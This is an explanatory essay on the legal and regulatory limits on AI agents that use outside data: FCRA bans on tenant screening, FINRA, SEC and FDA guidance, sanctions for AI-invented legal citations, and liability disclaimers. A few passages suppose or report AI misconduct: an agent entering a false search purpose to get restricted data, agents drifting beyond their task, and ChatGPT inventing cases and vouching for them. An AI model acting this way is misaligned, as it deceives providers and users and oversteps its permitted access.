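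LSEG can write informative notices too. Its *AI explainability note* reports that a system for answering questions about public companies is still in beta, that both people and software have tested it, and that one step, parsing, is 95% accurate. An agent could use these facts. But LSEG would have no reason to delete its boilerplate after publishing them, so agents will probably have to pick the useful sentences out of the standard ones for a long time.

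### Accurate data that an agent may not use

A landlord in the United States might ask an agent to look into someone who has applied to rent a flat. The agent can call a people-search tool, which compiles profiles of people from many records. Several companies sell such data to developers. EnformionGO's *The Leading People and Contact Enrichment API* advertises more than 120 billion records and response times under 300 milliseconds.

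EnformionGO states on its help page that customers may look up relatives, neighbours and potential dates, but may not screen tenants, employees, household workers or people applying for credit, insurance or scholarships. So a parent may look up the woman next door as a neighbour, but may not run the same search to decide whether to hire her as a nanny. Because the query is the same in both cases, the agent has to know the purpose of the search to tell whether it is allowed.

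The landlord's request is on the banned list, although the data would be useful for it. The same help page describes filters for estimated income and credit score. The ban is not evidence about whether a profile is right, so Bayes' rule doesn't help here. Even if an agent were 99% sure of a profile, or had confirmed it against court records, the ban on using it would still apply.

#### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

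The reason for these bans is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US law on the information that businesses use to judge people. Two definitions in the U.S. Code, which collects federal statutes, determine when it applies:

- A *consumer report* is information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation or way of life, and that someone uses, expects to use or collects to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things.
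- A *consumer reporting agency* is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people, for a fee, in order to supply consumer reports to others.

Both definitions depend on purpose, so the same criminal record can be part of a consumer report when one company supplies it but not when another does. *When is a tenant background screening company a "consumer reporting agency"?*, guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, says that reports that help landlords choose tenants can be consumer reports. A company that supplies them must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible, get its clients to certify their purpose, show people their files and investigate disputes. A people-search company that avoids being covered by the law has none of these duties, and a rejected tenant may have no way to correct the company's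 mistakes.

The law also binds whoever uses the report. Under the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, nobody may obtain or use a consumer report without a permitted purpose and a certification of that purpose. Employers generally have to tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission before they obtain a report. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, they must provide a copy and a description of the applicant's rights.

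An agent therefore has to consider the restriction before it looks anything up. If an agent helping with recruitment looks up a candidate without being asked, and the result counts as a consumer report, the employer may have broken the law before anyone reads it, and leaving the result out of the final answer would not undo that.

#### When "not a consumer reporting agency" fails

People-search companies usually combine their ban with a statement that they are not consumer reporting agencies. A company can set its own terms of use, but it can't choose its legal status. The FTC has brought several cases against companies whose conduct did not match their notices.

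Spokeo sold profiles that could include a person's hobbies, religion and photographs. The FTC alleged that from 2008 to 2010 it marketed them to recruiters with the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume". Inside Privacy's *FTC Enters into Consent Order with Spokeo over Fair Credit Reporting Act* recounts that in 2010 Spokeo amended its terms to say it was not a consumer reporting agency and to ban uses covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC alleged that Spokeo did nothing to enforce the ban. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012, without admitting to breaking the law.

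Filiquarian sold 99-cent phone apps that searched criminal records. Its disclaimers stated that the records were not for screening employees, and that anyone who used them that way was solely responsible for complying with the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But according to the FTC, one of its advertisements began "Are you hiring somebody" and recommended the app for finding out whether the person had a record. The FTC argued that the disclaimers could not outweigh this, and Filiquarian settled in 2013. The FTC had already warned the developers of six other apps that if they had reason to believe people were using their reports for hiring, both they and those customers had to comply with the Act, regardless of any disclaimers on their websites. A landlord or employer therefore can't treat a provider's "we are not a consumer reporting agency" as proof that the Act doesn't apply.

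In 2023 the FTC announced a $5.8 million settlement with TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate. Both had disclaimers on their websites, but the FTC alleged that they bought search advertising for phrases such as "best background check for landlords". They also promoted their reports as "the MOST ACCURATE information available to the public", although their suppliers expressly disclaimed accuracy and, according to the FTC, the companies checked nothing themselves. The suppliers' disclaimers may well have been boilerplate, but the companies still had no basis for claiming the data was accurate, and neither would an agent that relied on a source with such a disclaimer.

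The companies settled all three cases, so no court tested the FTC's allegations. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the principle behind them in *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters Corp* (2019), but ruled for the provider. Thomson Reuters runs CLEAR, a search service mainly for police and government agencies. It banned uses that the Act covers and enforced the ban by vetting new subscribers, requiring subscribers to renew their promise of compliance every two years, and making users confirm an approved purpose before each search. Thomson Reuters received reports that 46 of the 144 million searches between 2012 and 2016 had violated the ban, and it closed the accounts behind 10 of them.

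One of the 46 concerned Lindsey Kidd, the leading candidate for a job at Georgia's public health department. The department rejected her after a CLEAR search wrongly showed a conviction for theft, and she could not get the error corrected in time. The court held that a company cannot escape the Act "by merely disclaiming an intent" to supply consumer reports, and that everything it does counts. Because Thomson Reuters had worked hard to prevent such uses, it was not a consumer reporting agency, and Kidd lost her claim under the Act. Her case shows that ignoring a use restriction the provider meant seriously can cause harm.

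#### Reading a people-search notice

A court order shows how these notices mix different statements. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Approving Stipulation for Prospective Relief* (2019), which Spokeo agreed to in a private lawsuit, required the company to put a long notice on every public profile for three years. For the landlord's agent, its parts have very different weight:

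- The ban on using profiles to decide on credit, insurance, jobs or housing rules out the landlord's request.
- The statement that Spokeo is not a consumer reporting agency is Spokeo's view of its own status. The agent can't rely on it.
- The warning that public sources may be incomplete, wrong or out of date is a fact about the data, but too general to help with a particular profile.
- The refusal to give any warranty is boilerplate.

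The order applied to Spokeo's public web pages and purchases on its site, where buyers had to agree to the ban. An agent that gets similar data through an API or an MCP server may see no notice. FullContact's *MCP Server Overview* tells existing customers that they can connect its identity data to their agents without signing new agreements. Any restrictions in the old agreement presumably still apply, but the agent has never seen them, so the deployer has to include them in the agent's instructions.

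Services like CLEAR that ask for the purpose of each search create another risk. If the purpose is an input to the tool, an agent could learn to enter whatever value makes the search succeed. An agent that entered "fraud prevention" for the landlord would be making a false statement on the landlord's behalf to get the data.

The landlord has a legitimate need, and other sources can meet it. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *FCRA Comprehensive Person Report* describes two versions of the company's report on individuals, a non-FCRA version and one for accounts that the company has approved for uses under the Act. An agent with access to both should choose by purpose, even if the non-FCRA report is more detailed. For employers, Checkr's *Developer Integrations* describes an MCP connection that lets agents ask about the background checks Checkr runs on candidates.

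## What regulators and professional bodies require

The landlord and the employer have their own legal duties, whatever their agents do. Regulators and professional bodies take a similar view of brokers, clinicians and lawyers who use AI. People in these fields often say that the duty to check information stays with the regulated firm or professional, wherever the information comes from.

That is mostly right about who is responsible, but it is less helpful on how much checking a particular source needs. It also offers little to someone whose own agent calls a source when no regulated firm is involved.

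### Finance: a duty to supervise

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises US brokerage firms and answers to the SEC. It oversees roughly 3,184 firms and more than 639,000 registered representatives, according to Almazora (2026), *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. Each year FINRA publishes a report based on what its supervision and enforcement teams have seen. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published on 9 December 2025, was the first of these reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

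The report indicates what FINRA's examiners will look for, but it creates no rules. *GenAI*, its chapter on generative AI, starts from the principle that existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. One of these is Rule 3110, a binding rule that requires a firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. Most of the chapter, though, lists things firms "may want to consider", such as testing a model's accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and having people review its answers. If a compliance officer asks an agent whether the firm must log every prompt, the agent shouldn't cite this chapter as requiring it.

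The chapter has little on outside data. FINRA warns that inaccurate client or market data can affect decisions, and that outdated training data can skew a model's output. It mentions data provenance, meaning where data came from, only in a point about criminals who use AI against a firm. *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity*, from the trade site GRC Report, describes a concern with outages and breaches at critical service providers. A secure supplier can still send a wrong price, and the chapter has no test for when an agent may rely on a supplier's data.

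Suppose a broker's AI agent looks up the fee for selling a fund early and takes the figure from a website that no regulator has authorised. FINRA's Rule 3110 doesn't forbid this. But if the figure is wrong and the broker repeats it to a client, FINRA's examiners would probably ask how the firm supervises the agent, including whether anyone had tested it, whether the logs show where the figure came from, and whether a person reviews such answers. The duty to check is therefore largely a duty to run a system that catches errors. Even a good system may miss some, and a firm may break the rule by having a poor one before any client gets a wrong answer.

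FINRA addressed agents again on 27 January 2026, when Ruppert, one of its senior officials, published the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). Ruppert sorted the agents that firms had begun to explore into six types, from conversational assistants to agents that execute trades, and warned that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. This matters for sources because an experienced broker may know that a certain fund database is usually a month behind, even if the database carries no notice of the delay. The post ends with a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements, offers no new interpretations and relieves firms of no existing obligation. That disclaimer is worth passing on to a user because it states what legal force the post has.

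FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA calls agents an emerging risk because they can drift beyond their intended task and compound invented information. Its suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. With the last safeguard, the broker's agent could still repeat a wrong exit fee from a bad source, but a person would have to make any sale that resulted.

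#### The SEC

The SEC's examiners publish their priorities each year, and the *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) opened with a notice that they were the views of staff and had "no legal force or effect". The priorities included the accuracy and oversight of AI, automated tools and "alternative data", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *The SEC's 2026 Examination Priorities*. Alternative data usually means information from outside company filings and price feeds, such as satellite images of car parks. *SEC 2026 Examination Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Dorsey, adds that examiners would assess advisers' policies for monitoring AI and whether their statements to investors were accurate.

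The SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027 on 23 October 2026. They cover more than 34,000 registered firms and other bodies. Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways from the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that the document calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term. An agent that searched the document only for "artificial intelligence" could miss the relevant passages. Hunter also describes a change of emphasis from what firms say about their AI to how they defend against attacks that use AI, such as deepfake voices.

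The older duty to recommend products that fit the client has more bearing on sources. Examiners will check whether a product's liquidity, volatility, time horizon and costs fit the client's profile, and Almazora notes that these include the cost of exiting. An adviser who recommended a fund based on a wrong exit fee could fail this check, whoever published the fee. Similarly, the SEC's own examiners plan to use AI, but Hunter reports that it should supplement their judgement rather than replace it.

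#### The UK and the EU

The UK's FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of the business. These rules bind the firms that the FCA regulates.

ESMA's main statement on AI in retail investment services, dated 30 May 2024, is guidance on an existing EU law that binds investment firms. ESMA says a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement extends to chatbots that staff use without their managers' knowledge. ESMA also asks firms to ensure that the data they feed into AI systems are relevant, sufficient and representative, which is closer to a duty about sources than anything in FINRA's chapter.

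Under general supervision, regulators don't keep a list of approved sources. The exceptions are the EU's rules on benchmarks and ratings, which make a source's status a condition of use. Elsewhere, a firm may choose a doubtful source, but it remains responsible for any errors it fails to catch.

### Medicine: sources a clinician can check

FDA goes into more detail, because the legal class of a piece of medical software can depend on the sources behind its recommendations.

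FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. It concerns software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how FDA reads a statute that is. Software meant for diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device under that law. If it is, FDA oversees it, and the maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. The statute excludes software that meets all of these criteria:

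1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a clinical guideline or a drug label.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

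#### Which sources count

Sources matter mainly under the second criterion, where FDA considers whether "well-understood and accepted sources" support the information's relevance to patient care. FDA is looking for evidence-based knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely accepts. Peer-reviewed papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks, and reference works from government agencies, professional organisations and accredited medical institutions can all qualify. A licence is neither required nor enough for a publisher to pass this test.

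The previous test, from 2022, depended on what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It was unclear what that covered, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Under the 2026 wording, information that rarely comes up in a consultation can still qualify if accepted sources support it.

Whether a data source is acceptable can depend on what the software uses it for. In one of FDA's examples, software uses a patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence to estimate the patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against that software, but it would regulate the software as a device if it also used genomic data that medicine does not accept for this purpose. In another example, software drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings. FDA would regulate it as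 a device if nobody could verify that its information comes from accepted sources.

The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) treats accepted sources as a condition that the radiology tool must meet, while the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists software that lacks such sources among FDA's examples of devices. On both readings, a weak source can bring the software under device regulation, but it doesn't make the software illegal.

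That is awkward for an agent that chooses its sources while it runs. A developer can assess a fixed set of guidelines and drug labels in advance. If the agent can also search the open web, it might support one recommendation with a clinical guideline and the next with a forum post. The developer would then struggle to show that the recommendations are based on accepted sources. The simplest answer would be to limit the agent to a list of assessed sources, but it would then miss useful material not yet on the list.

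openFDA is a harder case than it looks. FDA counts approved drug labels as suitable medical information. Its examples of software that is not a device include alerts about drug interactions, provided that they use the current FDA-approved label or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. These appear in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance. But openFDA's text may differ from the approved label, so a developer whose alerts relied on it alone might have trouble showing that they used the approved wording.

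#### What independent review involves

FDA recommends that developers describe the software's purpose, intended users and required inputs, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of any validation studies. Clinicians should be able to identify the sources, including the date or version of a guideline. The output should also show gaps in the patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values.

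Two examples in the Innolitics transcript show how demanding this is. Each ranks treatments for a clinician by searching a database of clinical studies.

- The first ranks cancer drugs. It explains how its developers selected the studies, gives the clinician the full reports with a summary of each study's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient and adds the warnings from current drug labels. It is not a device.
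- The second ranks treatments for depression. The clinician can't get the full reports, and the software doesn't identify the closest studies or show the label warnings. It is a device.

Naming the studies would probably not have been enough for the depression software to meet the standard. To meet it, an agent would have to show the documents behind each recommendation, their dates or versions, and anything it looked for but didn't find. The ToolUniverse fault, in which a tool returned an empty warnings section and reported success, would have hidden such a gap from a clinician trying to check.

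FDA's reasoning relies on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Urgency makes this worse because the clinician has less time to consider anything else. FDA therefore holds that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, however good its sources.

The duty to check stays with the professional, but FDA accepts that a doctor can't really check without the time or the material to do so. In those cases the doctor remains responsible for the treatment, but FDA also regulates the software, which places duties on its maker.

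#### What changes when the user is a patient

The earlier question about warfarin and aspirin relates to another of FDA's examples, software that lets a health professional enter several drug names and see the known interactions. The pharmacy chain could give such a checker to its pharmacists or directly to its customers.

| Criterion | Checker for pharmacists | Same checker, making recommendations to customers |
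|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met |
| Medical information | Met, if the sources are accepted ones | Met, on the same condition |
| Recommendations to a health professional | Met | Not met |
| A professional can review the basis | Met, if the checker shows enough of it | Not met, because no professional takes part |

Who the software is meant for can affect whether it is a device, even when the data and code are the same. FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and gives an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes as an example.

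FDA will not necessarily act against every such tool. Its policies on medical apps and general wellness products still apply, and under them it chooses not to enforce the device rules for some software, based on its understanding of the risks. FDA also says it supports wider access to decision support for patients, and has promised more examples.

FDA's guidance leaves several questions open for now. A tool that shows a customer the passage on aspirin from warfarin's label may only be displaying information, while one that adds "so you should not take it" plainly makes a recommendation. Many of an agent's answers would fall in between. The criteria also depend on what the software's maker intends it for, and none of the guidance's examples is a general-purpose assistant that someone asks about a drug. FDA also does not explain what could replace independent review for patients, who may be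 able to open a clinical study but not judge it.

EU law has no equivalent of the exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which binds manufacturers, software with a medical purpose can be a device whether a professional or a patient uses it. If it provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment, it generally needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The EU's non-binding guidance to manufacturers excludes software that only stores or transmits data or performs a simple search. A basic label search could fall outside the EU rules, but an agent that applied the label to one patient's medicines would probably be covered.

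### Law: a duty to read the case

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary association of US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI on 29 July 2024. The opinion advises lawyers on how to apply the association's model rules of professional conduct, but lawyers are bound only by the version of those rules in force in their own state.

According to the ABA, a lawyer who relies on an AI tool's output without appropriate independent verification could breach the duty of competence. How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread the whole set by hand. A tool built for legal work may also need less checking than a general one, especially if the lawyer has had good experience with it. The ABA therefore lets lawyers check a source less if it has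 a good record, but they still have to decide how much checking is enough.

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies, under a binding rule of procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, but did not check LexisNexis or Westlaw, the two leading legal databases where ChatGPT said they could be found.

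Later cases show that the duty remains when lawyers use a better tool or someone else does the research. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a court-appointed special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. About nine of the 27 legal citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyers had used Google Gemini and two professional products from the publisher of Westlaw, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor's client had done the legal research with the help of AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The High Court in England found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

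Penalties have also grown. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers from filing invented citations. The judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case.

The argument that the duty to check remains with the lawyer is strongest for case citations, partly because a lawyer can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists. An agent that drafts a brief can do much of this checking by opening every case it cites in a recognised database and comparing the quoted words with the judgment. It should also check whether a later court has overruled the case and whether the case comes from the right jurisdiction, since a genuine judgment can still be the wrong authority. The lawyer then needs to see the results of these checks, because an agent's statement that "all citations verified" is only slightly better than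 ChatGPT's assurance to the lawyer in *Mata* that the cases it had invented were real.

### Chatbots that pose as professionals

Professional duties bind people who hold a licence. A chatbot holds none, and several US states have passed laws to stop AI products from suggesting otherwise. The laws prohibit different things:

- *California's AB 489*, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars AI developers and deployers from using titles, phrases or design features that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce it.
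- *Nevada's AB 406*, in effect since July 2025, forbids providers of AI systems from representing that a system can provide professional mental or behavioural health care.
- *Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, goes beyond labels. It bars AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative and certain supporting tasks. Penalties run up to $10,000 per violation.

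The effect of a disclaimer depends on what the law prohibits. A chatbot that clearly states it is not a doctor is less likely to create the false impression that California prohibits. Illinois prohibits chatbots from conducting therapy, so a chatbot that does so could break the law even if it says it is not a therapist. Similarly, the people-search companies' conduct could make them consumer reporting agencies regardless of what their notices said.

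These laws do not stop an agent from looking up medical sources and quoting them. An assistant that repeats the warning on warfarin's label and names its publisher is not claiming to be licensed. The risk is greater when the source's text contains such a claim. If a symptom-checking tool returned "our doctors have reviewed your case" and no doctor had, an agent that repeated the line to a user in California could create the impression the law forbids. Developers should therefore require evidence for statements about human professionals in a tool's output.

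### When a consumer's own agent calls the source

In most of these examples, a firm or professional stands between the source and the person who uses the answer. Suppose instead that the customer who takes warfarin asks a general-purpose agent. The agent calls the same openFDA wrapper that the pharmacy's assistant would have called, and might get the same wrong label. No pharmacist or pharmacy is involved, and the customer has no professional duty to check the answer and probably couldn't spot the error.

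Much the same happens in finance. FINRA's rules bind its member firms, and SEC examiners visit registered firms. If a saver's own agent reads an unregistered newsletter and picks a share, the saver's broker may receive only an order to buy. Almazora describes the SEC's Regulation Best Interest as requiring brokers to put retail customers' interests first when they make recommendations. A broker who made no recommendation generally has no duty under that rule to ask where the customer got the idea.

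Some law still applies, but it attaches to other parties:

- *The source* must follow any rules that govern its own activity. A firm that needs authorisation to give investment advice needs it whether a person or an agent reads the advice.
- *The agent's developer* may come under the same rules as a professional service. An agent that gives savers personalised advice on shares could bring its developer under the registration rule at issue in *Lowe v. SEC*. An agent that its developer intends for treatment decisions could be a medical device.
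- *Anyone who markets the agent* must avoid deceiving consumers. The FTC acted on this against DoNotPay, which sold a subscription to what it called a robot lawyer. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC made the order final in early 2025.

These rules leave a large gap. The wrapper's developer may need no authorisation to pass on label text, and a general-purpose agent may have no intended medical use and be marketed accurately. In that case, no regulator's guidance makes anyone responsible for comparing the agent's answer with the approved label. Liability for any harm is a separate matter, and a right to compensation would not ensure that someone checks the answer before the customer takes the aspirin.

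So far, regulators have addressed this mostly by warning consumers. In March 2025 ESMA warned people who use public AI tools for investing that financial authorities generally neither authorise nor monitor those tools, and that the tools' information may be out of date or wrong. This leaves the checking to consumers, who are the least equipped to do it. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could reshape retail finance over the longer term, including through agents that act for consumers.

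The developer can fill the gap better than the consumer can. It can test a wrapper against approved labels before offering it to millions of users. It can also have the agent show the date and publisher of what it found and suggest that the consumer call a pharmacist, who does have a professional duty to get the answer right.

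## Who bears the loss when a source is wrong

Checking an answer against an official document takes time, so someone will eventually skip it. Suppose a client of a two-person advice firm in England wants to move £80,000 out of an investment fund. The adviser asks an AI agent what the fund charges for leaving early. The agent calls a wrapper, which returns a table from a website that publishes fund charges, and the agent reports that there is no charge. The fund actually charges 5% to anyone who leaves before March. The adviser recommends selling in December, and the client pays £4,000 that they could have avoided by waiting three months.

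The website disclaims all warranties and liability. The client could try to recover the money from the firm, the agent's developer, the wrapper's author or the website's publisher. The chance of success depends partly on where the error arose. The publisher may have typed the wrong charge, the wrapper may have read the wrong row, or the model may have misread a correct reply. The firm's logs may be the only way to tell which happened.

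### The client's claim against the firm

The client has a contract with the firm and probably with nobody else in the chain. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to perform a service for a consumer with reasonable care and skill. Professional negligence law sets a similar standard, that of a reasonably competent adviser. Neither makes the adviser guarantee every figure, so the client has to show that the firm was careless as well as wrong.

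An adviser should be able to check the exit charge in minutes, because the fund's own documents state it. Although the publisher's disclaimer is weak evidence of whether the table is accurate, it makes the firm's position worse because it gave the firm notice that the publisher would not stand behind the figure.

If the firm has its own disclaimer, such as a line in the client agreement about errors in AI-generated figures, it won't help much. The 2015 Act stops a business from excluding liability to consumers for careless service, or from capping it below the price of the service. FCA rules also forbid investment firms from excluding their regulatory duties to clients, and a private client can sue for losses caused by a breach of those rules. An American firm would face a similar obstacle, since the Investment Advisers Act voids any term in which a client waives the Act's protection.

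Air Canada tried a different defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at once and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It also saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the airline's website more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

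The decision does not bind other courts. Its facts also differ, because the chatbot had misstated the airline's own policy, whereas the advice firm's agent repeated someone else's figure. That difference probably doesn't excuse the firm, since the client asked the firm for advice and never dealt with the website.

California has written part of this reasoning into statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't affect other defences, so a firm could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that the bad figure did not cause the loss, or that the publisher should bear part of it.

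### When a disclaimer protects the publisher

The client has no contract with the publisher, so it would have to sue for negligent misstatement, meaning careless information that causes a loss. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a disclaimer defeated such a claim.

Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had booked advertising for a company called Easipower and would have to pay for it if Easipower did not. The agency had its bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether Easipower was sound. Heller replied that Easipower was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements", in a letter that disclaimed responsibility. Easipower then went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

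In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that a person who gives careless information can owe damages for a purely financial loss, even without a contract, but only if they assumed responsibility towards whoever relied on it. Heller, a bank, had refused responsibility in the same letter that gave the information, so the advertising agency that relied on it recovered nothing. Heller had also remarked that the sums in question were larger than it was used to seeing, which was a more useful warning than the disclaimer.

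A publisher of fund charges has a better argument than Heller that it owes no duty, because Heller knew that someone was asking about a particular company. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had relied on the audited accounts to buy shares, because the auditors had not prepared them for that purpose. The publisher of a website that anyone can read has even less connection with the client. So if the wrapper had stripped out the disclaimer, the publisher would lose that defence but could probably still rely on the argument that it owed the client no duty.

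English law also limits the effect of disclaimers. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed that a chimney had lost its support. The buyer had paid for the valuation and relied on it, and the chimney later collapsed. The surveyor's disclaimer was clear, but the House of Lords found it unreasonable and therefore ineffective. The judges considered the parties' bargaining power, whether the buyer could practically have got advice elsewhere, how hard the task was, and who could better bear or insure against the loss. Consumer cases now fall under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which tests whether a notice is fair.

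On those factors, a free website would probably keep its protection, because the client did not pay to use it and the right figure was available in the fund's documents. A company that sold the same table to savers as a reliable guide to charges would be less likely to keep that protection.

US courts have been cautious too. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an electronic news service lost money after reading a report that gave prices in Canadian dollars without identifying the currency. A New York court dismissed the claim, holding that the subscriber's relationship with Dow Jones was no closer than a newspaper reader's with the publisher.

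Official publishers can be even harder to sue. The US government does not accept liability for misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the buyers of a house had relied on a careless federal appraisal, much as the English buyer relied on the surveyor. The Supreme Court held that they could not recover. A patient misled by an error in openFDA would probably face the same barrier, even without openFDA's disclaimer.

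Publishers have a reasonable case for protection from liability for errors. Someone who puts a table online can't know whether a reader will use it to settle a bet or move a pension, and a publisher that had to cover every loss caused by a mistake might stop publishing. This case is weaker for a company that charges for its data and knows how its customers use it.

### The wrapper's author and the developer

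Many wrappers are open-source projects that developers share for free, often under the MIT licence, which provides the code "as is" and excludes the developer's liability. The client never agreed to that licence, but the developer did not know the client existed and took on no responsibility towards them. The client's claim would probably fail even if the wrapper had read the wrong row, and a hobbyist might have no money to pay it. If the firm had bought the wrapper from a company, it could at least seek compensation under the sales contract.

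The firm normally has a contract with the agent's developer. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have capped most liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the firm pays £40 a month, it could recover at most £480 of the £4,000 it owes its client. It would also have to prove that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the terms include a warning that answers may be wrong. Under English law, a court can strike down an unreasonable exclusion of liability in one business's standard terms with another, but such contracts are often governed by another country's law.

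A saver who used the agent directly would be a customer of the developer. OpenAI's terms of use effective December 2024 required users to check answers before relying on them and prohibited treating them as a sole source of truth. The terms limited liability to the greater of $100 or 12 months' payments. Anthropic has likewise told users in its consumer terms to confirm answers independently. Developers revise these terms often, so a firm or saver with a claim needs the version in force when the loss occurred.

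Such warnings can help a developer in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's defamation claim, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. The case offers only limited guidance on financial losses, because the journalist didn't believe the story and quickly found it to be false, while the advice firm's client believed the figure and acted on it.

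### One loss, several disclaimers

Investors can now connect their own agents to their brokerage accounts without going through an advice firm. The US broker Tradier offers an MCP server for this. Its *MCP Data Disclosure* (27 August 2026) states that any answers are "produced by the applicable third-party AI system—not by Tradier", that Tradier does not monitor or validate them, and that the customer is "solely responsible" for judging their accuracy.

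Suppose Tradier's server sends an agent an out-of-date share price, the agent repeats it exactly, and the customer trades on it. The error came from Tradier, although Tradier's description is true in the narrow sense that the AI system produced the sentence. The disclosure groups all information "generated through the MCP Server" with the AI's own analysis and does not distinguish a price the AI invented from one it copied accurately.

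In its December 2024 terms, by contrast, OpenAI disclaims responsibility for output from third-party services and describes it as subject to those services' own terms. So if a customer complained to both companies, Tradier could reply that the AI had produced the answer, and OpenAI could reply that the price had come from a third party.

tastytrade and Interactive Brokers take much the same position as Tradier. tastytrade makes customers responsible for how they configure its server, including for trades that an agent places unsupervised. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* states that the broker does not guarantee data customers receive through an AI service they chose themselves.

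| Party | What it disclaims | Where it directs the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Tradier | The content of answers from connected AI systems | The AI system as the author, and the customer's own checks |
| tastytrade | Output and trading by the customer's AI system | The customer, who must monitor it |
| Interactive Brokers | The accuracy of data that come through the customer's AI service | The customer, who should verify them |
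| OpenAI | Errors in answers, and output from third-party services | The user's own checks, and the third party's terms |
| Author of an MIT-licensed wrapper | Any defect in the code | Nobody |

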